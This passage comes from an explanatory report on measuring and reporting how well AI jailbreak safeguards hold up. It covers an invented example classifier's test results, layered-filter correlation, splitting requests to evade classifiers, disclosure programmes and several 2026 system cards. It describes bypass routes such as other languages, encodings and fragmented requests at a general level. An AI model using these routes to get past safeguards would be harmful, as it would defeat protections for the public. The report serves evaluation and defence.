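| LAA | A template plus random search | 72% | 52% | 63% |
| Average of all 19 | | 51% | 13% | 27% |

RA-LLM's average attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks are in the set. It would be 2% for only the five attacks RA-LLM handles best and 29% for only the five it handles worst. The undefended rates matter too. Cipher's 17% success rate against RA-LLM is close to the average, but it was also 17% without any defence, so RA-LLM didn't reduce it.

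Cao, Cao and colleagues (2024) built RA-LLM to defend against both strings like GCG's and popular hand-written jailbreaks. LAA combines a written template with a string found by search, so its 52% result arguably counts as a failure within RA-LLM's coverage.

The perplexity filter has a narrower target. Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe it as effective against optimisation attacks like GCG, whose strings tend to look like gibberish. If only GCG counts as covered, the attack success rate is 3% inside coverage and 29% outside. But Random Search and LAA also optimise their text. If they count as covered too, the rates are 30% inside and 27% outside, and the filter no longer looks better against the attacks it covers. Nobody can separate the two sets of results until the developers say which attacks are "like GCG".

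Small differences in the table mean little, because the undefended rates are averages over 19 automated graders whose results often differed. For GCG, the individual graders' rates ranged from 0% to 95%.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to report the two sets of results separately. The researchers took one example of each jailbreak strategy, automatically generated many similar ones, and trained an input classifier on them. The classifier reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on jailbreaks like the examples, and by a factor of more than 15 on a set that differed from them. A reader who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate how well the classifier handles new variants. Reports also need to give the starting rate, because a reduction factor alone doesn't show how often attacks still succeed. If 48% of attacks succeeded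 without the classifier, for example, reductions by factors of 240 and 15 would leave success rates of 0.2% and 3.2%.

### A results table

Heron's results might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| | Inside coverage | Outside: Polish | Outside: 200-message conversations | Outside: teams of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers tested | 59 | 20 | 20 | Not tested |
| Budget for each | 40 hours, 2,000 messages or $500 | Same | Same | Not tested |
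| Successful attackers | 0 | 7 (35%) | 1 (5%) | Not tested |
| 95% interval | 0% to 5% | 15% to 59% | 0.1% to 25% | Not tested |
| Successes with Heron switched off | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | Not tested |
| Worst attack family | Encoding (best attempt got 5 of 10 answers) | Encoding (5 of the 7 successes) | Gradual persuasion (the only success) | Not tested |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 0.06% overall, 1.4% in biology | All biology (intended), 3% of cooking | 0.3% overall, 6% in biology | Not tested |

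The inside interval is one-sided, since the claim sets only a maximum, and the others are two-sided.

The last row is included because a mitigation can also stop attacks by making the system less useful, as the tool filter in Zhu and colleagues' tests did. In an experiment in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a strict set-up for protecting an agent allowed no harm in 36 attacked runs, though by the 3/n rule this is still compatible with a true rate of about 8%. With that set-up, the agent completed only 12 of 24 harmless tasks, failing all 12 that needed the network. With two other set-ups, it completed all 24. One of these allowed harm in 4 of 36 attacked runs. The other allowed harm in 2, but those two runs repeated the same task, so they are evidence of a single weakness.

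The worst-family row shows whether the remaining failures are spread out or concentrated. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) automatically develops protective software for AI agents. Across 1,050 held-out attacks, this software reduced the number that succeeded from 479 to 105, a success rate of 10%. But 57 of the 105 involved operating systems and files, 41 involved finance and only 7 involved telecommunications. The overall 10% would be a poor guide to the risk for an operator whose agent manages files.

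Of the 53 types of risk in that test, 28 had no successes with the protective software. Seven of those also had none without it, so their zeros are not evidence that the software works.

The worst family's result can also be partly due to chance. If testers try 19 families 20 times each, and every family has a true success rate of 5%, there is about a 77% chance that at least one will have a measured rate of 15% or more. Testers should repeat the test on a family with fresh attacks before calling it a special weakness.

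### Reading the results

Heron's claim holds inside coverage, because none of the 59 attackers in the plan succeeded. The result in Polish doesn't change that, but it shows that using Polish is an easy way around the protection. Heron probably still helps in Polish, since more than twice as many attackers succeeded there with it switched off. The company could keep Polish speakers out of biology more reliably, hire graders and train Heron on Polish, or accept the risk and say so beside the 5% figure.

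Sometimes a mitigation gives no protection outside the boundary because of how it works. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) describes a layer of fixed rules around a learned model that grants or denies access. The layer never grants access in the cases the rules cover, provided it recognises every such case and receives every request. In all other cases it passes on the model's decision unchanged, so the rate of unsafe decisions is the same as it would be without the rules. Pooling the two sets of results would credit the rules with decisions the model got right by itself.

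The result for long conversations is harder to interpret. One success in 20 is compatible with the 5% rate claimed for Heron inside its coverage, but also with a rate of 25%. It is too early to write that Heron "holds" in long conversations. A better result from more attackers could justify extending the claim to them.

If seven of the 59 inside attackers had succeeded, the claim would have failed, even with good outside results in Polish. Outside results can still help explain an inside failure. If Heron fails in Spanish but holds in long English conversations, it probably has a language problem.

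Untested cases should be labeled "not tested", because readers can easily mistake a blank cell for a zero. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists 660 pairs of attacks and safeguards that its sources explicitly connect. Where nobody had tested the safeguard against the attack, the survey records "not evaluated" rather than an estimate of how well the safeguard would work.

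### How much of the protection comes from the model

Developers who put a classifier in front of a model usually report refusals for the whole system, many of which may come from the model's own training. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a free way to separate the two. When the classifier blocks a request, the software returns a fixed refusal and the model never receives the request. Testers can count the classifier's blocks by searching for that exact text, then use a grader to count the model's refusals among the remaining replies. The classifier's share is its blocks divided by all refusals.

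WildGuard, a moderation model that reads only text, was tested in front of two open models that also accept images. Each setting used 100 harmful requests.

| What WildGuard received | Its blocks | The model's refusals | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| An encoded attack, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
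| The plain request behind the encoded attack | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The situation in the last row can easily arise in a test, but it can't arise in real use because an operator doesn't have the decoded version of an attack. Zhang and colleagues found that released testing code often stores only one version of each prompt, so anyone who reuses the code unchanged may give the defence the decoded prompt. In their experiment, this lowered the attack success rate from 25–48% to 1%. With another defence, ECSO, the largest measured benefit shrank from 63 percentage points to 3 when ECSO received only what an attacker would send.

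In the first row, the request is outside WildGuard's coverage. In a separate test without encoding, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as text and none when the same words were sent as images. It blocked no harmless images either, because the software never passes it images.

The overall refusal rate can hide whether the guard produced the refusals. On one model, 100 requests in images led to 91 refusals with a text-only guard and 100 with a guard that reads images. The text-only guard produced none of the 91, while the other guard produced 99 of the 100. On Pixtral-12B, which often answers such requests, attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that reads images. A company that relies on a guard's reported score may therefore lose most of its protection when it changes the model behind the guard.

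The guard's share doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevents. Suppose a model alone would refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests. A guard blocks 95 of them first, and the model refuses four of the other five. The guard's share is 96%, but it reduces harmful answers only from ten to one. A report needs both the share and a run with the guard switched off, such as the one in Heron's table.

### Whether layers fail together

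Two filters that each stop 90% of attacks might be expected to stop 99% together. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first filter, and if the failures are independent, the second stops 90 of those. If both filters miss the same 100 attacks, the second one adds nothing. For two filters that check the same prompts, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the formula

joint rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

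where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that get past each filter and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With both shares at 10%, the joint rate is 1% for a correlation of 0, 5.5% for 0.5 and 10% for 1.

Pooling inside and outside tests can create such a correlation by itself. For example, two filters might each let through 2% of attacks inside coverage and 60% outside, with independent failures on each side. In an even mix of tests, each lets through 31%, so if their failures were also independent across the whole mix, 9.6% of attacks would get past both. The actual rate is 18%, the average of 0.04% inside and 36% outside. This higher rate looks like evidence of a shared flaw, but it arises because both filters are weaker outside the boundary.

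The study tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, searching separately for a way past each one. Pairs of the six weaker safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. But two independent runs of the attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and accounting for that lowered the average correlation between safeguards from 0.585 to 0.171. The experiment therefore couldn't show that any particular pair of safeguards shares a weakness, and it doesn't show that they fail independently either.

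In that experiment the attacker could use a different prompt against each safeguard, so the correlations can't be used in the formula for a shared prompt. They show which requests are vulnerable, but the security of a deployed stack depends on whether one prompt can get past every layer.

The safeguards' strength also varied with the kind of attack. A filter against improbable text blocked every prompt that ended in a GCG-type string but none of 100 fluent ones. A probe on the model's activations blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the fluent attacks. Only a guard model was consistent, blocking at least 96% of each kind of prompt. It reduced the fluent attacks' success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. But another attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model with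 a thirtieth of the search budget.

Against most attacks, then, the seven layers gave little more protection than a single layer, and a buyer who judged the stack by its number of layers would be misled. The only reliable test is to attack the assembled stack. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, estimates from the separate layers predicted a lower attack success rate than the assembled stack actually had. They also predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, when it refused 83%. A report on a layered defence should give results for the whole stack and for the stack without its strongest layer, to show how much the defence depends on that layer.

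### What a good score leaves open

Even a score for the whole stack may not describe the product people use. Xin, Chen and colleagues point out in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that earlier jailbreak evaluations tested only models and ignored the content filters that products usually add. Such a test could make a product seem easier to attack than it is. Testing a filter alone can mislead in either direction, because the model behind it may refuse what the filter misses or be unusually willing to help.

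Attackers can also split a harmful request into innocent-looking ones, as Rando and colleagues noted. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) examines attackers who send the pieces as separate queries. A classifier can then score perfectly on individual conversations while the attacker still gets help with a dangerous project. Detecting this takes a defence that remembers earlier queries and a test that grades what the attacker has assembled by the end. Heron's test requires whole answers to ten secret questions, so it would catch some of these attacks, but an attacker who needs only the missing pieces of a plan might never ask a question that the graders recognise.

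A harder problem arises when an attacker's request is identical to a legitimate one. Suppose 99 vaccine researchers and one attacker send a chatbot the same question with the same explanation of why they need the answer. Any rule that relies only on the text must treat all 100 alike. If it answers half of the researchers' requests on average, it will also answer the attacker half the time. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* derives a general version of this limit and concludes that a system can't offer useful capability, reliable safety and open access together if attackers can copy the evidence it relies on.

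The limit applies only where the same answer helps both kinds of user, so it has little bearing on requests with no legitimate purpose. The paper proposes adding a trusted credential that is hard to copy and helps predict what a person will do with the answer. A laboratory badge might be hard to copy without helping much with that prediction. For Heron, the difficulty is in the annex of borderline requests. If the annex counts a vaccine researcher's question as harmless, graders won't record a success when an attacker asks it, and the result will stay at 0 out of 59 however useful the answer was.

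## Publishing a coverage claim and checking someone else's

Heron's coverage statement and test results would help a buyer, but attackers could read them too. They would learn from the statement that the company hasn't tested Heron against teams, and from the results that seven of 20 attackers succeeded in Polish. The company has to decide how much of this to publish.

### What attackers gain from a published boundary

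The argument for keeping gaps secret is that attackers have limited time and could use a published list to decide where to focus. Someone who would have given up after a few days of failure in English might read the results table and switch to Polish.

The traditional reply comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Security engineers now apply this principle to many other systems, and Carlini and colleagues' rule that the attacker knows how a defence works is a version of it. A mitigation that works only while its design is secret will fail when someone leaks or guesses the design. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find faults in it.

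Kerckhoffs's principle only partly fits a classifier. A cipher's key is a short secret that its owner can replace in seconds, and the design is useless to an attacker without it. Heron has no key, and its weakness in Polish comes from its training, which the company can't change overnight. Anyone who learns of the weakness can exploit it at once. The principle is a good reason to publish how Heron works and what it is for, but a poor reason to publish a list of gaps that attackers can still exploit.

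Secrecy protects only what is hard to discover. Trying Polish takes one message, so keeping that result secret might gain the company a day, while hiding an attack that took skilled testers weeks to find might give it enough time for a fix.

| What the company could publish | How an attacker could learn it anyway | Cost of using it | A sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron covers biological weapons and not chemical ones | By asking about chemical weapons | Low | Publish |
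| Nobody has tested Heron against teams | Only from the company | High | Publish |
| Attackers often succeed in Polish | By trying it for a day | Low | Close the gap quickly, then publish |
| A particular encoding got answers to five of the ten questions | By weeks of skilled work | Low, once known | Tell auditors now, and publish the attack family after a fix |

A general statement of scope reveals little that would help an attacker. People who want a chemical weapon will ask about chemical weapons whatever Heron's documents contain, and they can't infer from "not tested" that an attack would work. The case for secrecy is strongest in the last row, where the gap is specific, hard to find and easy to exploit.

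Secrecy can also hide a mitigation from the people it affects. Willison (2026) quotes the documentation Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which described measures to make the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports an immediate outcry because the company planned to degrade the answers subtly. Two days after publication, Anthropic added a note to Fable 5's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies a release, acknowledging that a previous version had described the initial form of these safeguards.

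Hiding a safeguard has some defensive value, because withholding feedback can slow an attacker down. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, attackers who couldn't see earlier attempts and replies never succeeded. But hiding a safeguard also prevents outsiders from measuring its false positives, since a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the safeguard interfered or the model was bad at the task. A company could avoid most of this problem by publishing that the safeguard exists and what it covers, and by letting auditors see when it acts.

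### Redacted versions and delays

One compromise is to publish a summary and give the full statement to people who can check it. The AI Security Institute sees value in sharing the full justification for a set of safeguards with relevant third parties, and possibly publishing a redacted version. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers who leave out something sensitive show it to an independent body and print that body's statement in the public report.

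Heron's public version could include the product, the harm, the attacker, the claim, the exclusions and the expiry date. The annex of borderline requests and the results for each attack family could stay in the full version. The independent body should then confirm that the full version exists and that the public version represents it fairly. A reader still has to trust the body, so the company should also disclose who paid it.

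Delayed publication is the usual compromise in computer security. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) explains that a researcher who reports a flaw traditionally waits a few months before publishing so that the vendor can fix it. In the meantime, the researcher can warn other affected companies privately. Since 1988 a coordination centre called CERT/CC has received such reports and passed them to every affected vendor.

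A deadline is less suitable for jailbreaks, because a patch may block one wording and miss another. Google has argued that fixing them takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They are partly right, but the classifier in *Rapid Response*, by Peng, Michael and colleagues, worked much better on close variants than on distant ones. After the delay, a company or researcher should therefore publish the attack family and the result, but keep the exact prompts private.

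### Reporting channels and their faults

Outside researchers often have no good way to report a failure, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for CBRN risks that required researchers to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The companies graded reports against rubrics that participants couldn't see. Anthropic's terms covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed.

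Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta either excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or had no such programme. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's newer jailbreak programme for Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for submissions, and it covers only cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak within days of its launch.

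They want developers to limit NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts, publish their grading rubrics, and keep the channels open all year. Later, an independent clearing house could grade the reports, warn all affected companies at the same time, and publish how long each fix took. Both have a stake in this, since one is a researcher whose report got no answer and the other heads a non-profit that tests models for developers. Even so, they argue convincingly that a company that boasts of surviving outside tests has a reason to grade a successful attack as minor.

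These faults also affect readers of a coverage claim. If testers can't publish without permission, a lack of published failures is weak evidence that none occurred.

### Ten questions for a reader

Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes tracing a system card from measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to a mitigation, and finally to the remaining risk. The questions below apply a similar test to a single robustness figure, starting with what the figure covers, because its size means little without that information.

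| Question | Answer that should raise doubt |
|---|---|
| 1. Which harms does the claim cover, and where is the line within each? | A bare label, such as "cyber" or "biology" |
| 2. Who is the attacker, and with what knowledge, access and budget? | "Malicious users", or a count of prompts with no hours or skill level |
| 3. Which version, product and settings did the testers attack? | An earlier version, or a set-up that customers don't get |
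| 4. Did any of the test attacks influence the design or tuning? | The best figure comes from the attack that prompted the fix |
| 5. Did attackers adapt to this mitigation and use the whole budget? | Only a replay of old jailbreaks |
| 6. What counted as success, and who decided? | The developer reclassified successes under rules that nobody can read |
| 7. What happened without the mitigation? | No comparison, or an assumed one |
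| 8. How many harmless requests did it block, and in which fields? | One overall rate, or none |
| 9. What is outside the boundary, and has anyone tested it? | No exclusions, or no distinction between "passed" and "not tested" |
| 10. Who ran the tests, could they publish freely, and what has changed since? | A contractor under an NDA, or a later update with no retest |

If one answer is doubtful, the reader should usually accept a narrower claim rather than reject the claim entirely. For example, on 1 July 2026, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls on the model in over 99% of cases. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed that problem, but the fourth question shows why it shouldn't be treated as a block rate for jailbreaks in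 general.

### Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) gives unusually full answers for cyber attacks. Both names refer to the same model, with one set of safeguards for the public (Fable) and another for vetted users (Mythos).

Fable 5.1's cyber boundary allows it to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source. Anthropic acknowledges that this also blocks some innocent work. The safeguards work in two stages, like the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they block.

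In a section called "Safeguards coverage", Anthropic reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" a test of examples from each harmful category. Coverage here means the share of harmful examples that the classifiers flag. The text doesn't include the number of examples or how they relate to the training data, so the result shows that the classifiers recognise the intended categories but shows little about how well they withstand an attacker.

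A separate test does use an adaptive attacker, with a stated budget, useful feedback and a clear success criterion. The attacker is a model without safety training that gets 400 calls to the guarded model. It can detect when a request is blocked, return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Software checks whether it has achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. In this test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

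Outside testers at Trajectory Labs also spent about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak, but that is a short search. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, finding none in 74 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one every 25 hours. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge found roughly one in 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 74-hour search would find none about 98% of the time.

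Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for none of 100 harmful queries and two of 100 dual-use queries, which have both harmful and legitimate uses. Its true success rate on similar harmful queries is probably below 3%, by the 3/n rule. For the dual-use queries, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 7%.

Trajectory Labs also reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic decided that none violated its policy. One involved finding and patching a vulnerability, which is allowed. In the other ten, testers split the task into individually harmless requests, such as a fix for a bug and a test of that fix. In four of those sessions they got a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps.

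Anthropic's decision is consistent with a boundary that applies to one request at a time. But a buyer who wants to know whether Fable 5.1 helps attackers should still care about those four exploits. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. Running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks would test this, but the card reports no such result.

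The headline also depends on a severity scale. Anthropic has found no "critical" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. It grades severity by how much a jailbreak adds to the attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A powerful jailbreak that takes an expert months to find could therefore receive a lower grade. Anthropic writes that breaking the safeguards is extremely difficult but possible.

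The card has a section on the robustness of the cyber safeguards, but no equivalent for biology. For biology, it lists protections, including classifiers, a bounty programme and rapid responses to jailbreaks, and refers readers to an August risk report for why Anthropic considers the risk low but not negligible. Readers can't check from the card alone how much effort an attacker would need to get past the protections.

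It is also unclear which version of the safeguards Fable 5.1 has. According to the card, it has the same biological safeguards that Anthropic deployed with Fable 5, but Anthropic had changed those safeguards on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The update was meant to reduce false positives, and dual-use work such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Some of the old blocks may have been correct, so the 85% figure doesn't measure the drop in false positives. A buyer should ask which version Fable 5.1 inherited and whether anyone attacked it after the change.

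The same model can score very differently in different configurations. Anthropic sent it harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the extra classifiers and monitoring that it uses in production:

| Test | API, no system message | Claude.ai, near-final system message |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0.34% |
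| Appropriate behaviour in long conversations about child safety | 84% | 100% |

Harmful answers were about eleven times as common through the API as on Claude.ai. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use while including too much practical detail. Still, a company that builds its own product on the API shouldn't quote the Claude.ai figure. It should also ask about any language its customers use that isn't among the seven.

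Such mistakes are easy to make because the names are inconsistent. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. In the section on harmful requests, "Mythos 5.1" sometimes means the API without a system message, although the table of results calls that configuration Fable 5.1. A reader should note the settings for each figure and ignore the name.

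In November the company released another version, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The September results don't carry over to it without new tests.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. This claim is relative, so a buyer also needs to know how robust the older model was. Part of the evidence comes from replaying jailbreaks found in earlier testing. These regression tests are worth running because old weaknesses can return, but OpenAI's developers knew those attacks in advance. The new rounds of automated red-teaming are more relevant to attackers who adapt.

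OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more when it flags a user as potentially high-risk. A red-teamer might therefore face the ordinary boundary at first and a stricter one after a few suspicious messages. A tester who wants to measure both should record whether the account was flagged at each stage.

The public version of GPT-6 Astra limits cyber work to defensive tasks such as secure code review and blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI plans to give trusted users more access through a programme called Daybreak, so a claim about the public version won't cover those users.

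The records for GPT-5.6 show why effort, results and versions need separate attention. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This figure measures effort, but a reader also needs to know what the search found and how the attackers worked.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an outside test of biology prompts, found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. In FAR.AI's test after the release, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a harmful answer to only one of 360 requests sent without a jailbreak. Neither figure can replace the other, because the two tests used different prompts and OpenAI may have changed the safeguards in between.

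By August, two versions were in use under the name GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had released an update while its coding product Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. OpenAI labelled the two by month in its documentation, which is a simple way to help readers match a result to a product.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards added in training, safeguards that act while the model is running, and account monitoring after launch. It assesses CBRN and cyber misuse separately and has a section on independent external testing for CBRN. This structure helps a reader match a mitigation to a harm.

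Argon also comes in more than one configuration. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first offered it to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind programme. Tests of the guarded product don't show whether those defenders might misuse the model or lose control of their accounts. Vetting is the mitigation for them, so a coverage claim should state who qualifies, what Google monitors, and what happens if someone steals a login.

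### What the standards ask for

The AI governance research organisation GovAI makes seven recommendations in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026). Two would fill the largest gaps in the Fable 5.1 card. Under the first, developers would report safeguard performance by category of biological risk, and false positives on harmless prompts, for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model. Under the second, they would report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do for those who succeed.

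Two more recommendations are for developers to specify how the safeguards must become stronger as the model becomes more helpful to an attacker, and how they will reassess the safeguards after new findings. The last two recommendations would give vetted researchers more access, with extra oversight to make up for the looser restrictions.

GovAI also sketches combined "safeguard levels" for judging whether a deployment is adequate against different kinds of attacker. A buyer would find a level easier to use than 40 separate figures. But a level could have the same problem as a single average if a strong result for one risk category offset a weak one for another. Setting the level by the weakest category would avoid that, provided the report still included the separate results.

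The AI Security Institute's principles also ask developers to document their evidence and their plan for reassessment, and to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.

The AI Security Institute's example safety case shows how a developer might make that decision. Red-teamers first estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past each part of the safeguards. The developer then combines these estimates in an "uplift model", along with tests of what the AI model can do and assumptions about who might misuse it, to estimate how far the safeguards reduce real-world harm.

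As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year would try to misuse a chatbot, and testers find that a jailbreak takes 30 hours. If 5% of them would persist that long, about 50 would succeed, and if 20% would, about 200 would succeed. The 30-hour estimate comes from red-teaming, but the evidence for the share who would persist is much weaker. The safety case shows that assumption, so a critic can change it and recalculate.

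The example also includes monitoring after release, for instance through a jailbreak bounty. If testers begin to find jailbreaks in three hours, the estimated risk rises and the developer has to respond. A rise in estimated risk is a better trigger for reviewing a claim than Heron's six-month expiry date alone, because it reflects what attackers can do. The Institute presents the example as one possible approach, and a developer with a different threat model would need other thresholds.

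STREAM was written for reporting what a model can do without restrictions, rather than what a mitigation covers. An active safeguard can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak, so McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to name the exact model version and the mitigations that were on. Reports on mitigations need the same two facts. Several other items would transfer easily, such as the number of runs, the agreement between graders, the results that would overturn the conclusion, and any serious disagreement about what the results mean.

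A good STREAM score shows only that a report is clear, since the standard doesn't grade the underlying test. Its checklist has no items for an attacker's budget, held-out attacks or false positives, so a developer adapting it for mitigations would have to add them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent experts to check developers' claims using information the public can't see. It describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues write that the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

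Their most useful proposal for coverage claims is that audit findings should state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. An audit of Fable 5's biology safeguards, for example, could have lapsed on 7 August and prompted a new test. Auditors would also choose their own measures, and companies could correct factual errors but not control the conclusions. The board, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

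Audits can also fail, particularly when the audited company pays for them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise auditors' contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and impose waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. Some of these researchers work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and might gain from more auditing, though the proposed rules would also apply to those organisations.

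### Laws and commitments

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to asking for a coverage statement. Companies that sign it agree to use mitigations that are robust to pressure such as jailbreaking, and to send the EU's AI Office a report describing those mitigations and their limitations. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. The public may see only a summary. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use it to help show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

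California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess mitigations. With each new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which third parties took part. They may redact sensitive material, but must describe what kind they removed and why, as far as they safely can. The Act does not require developers to list the attackers, languages or configurations that a mitigation covers, or to publish an outside tester's full results. Anthropic says its compliance framework is meant to satisfy both the Act and the EU Code.

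New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit will help with coverage claims only if the auditor examines the mitigations as well as the paperwork.

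The White House accord is voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards exist.
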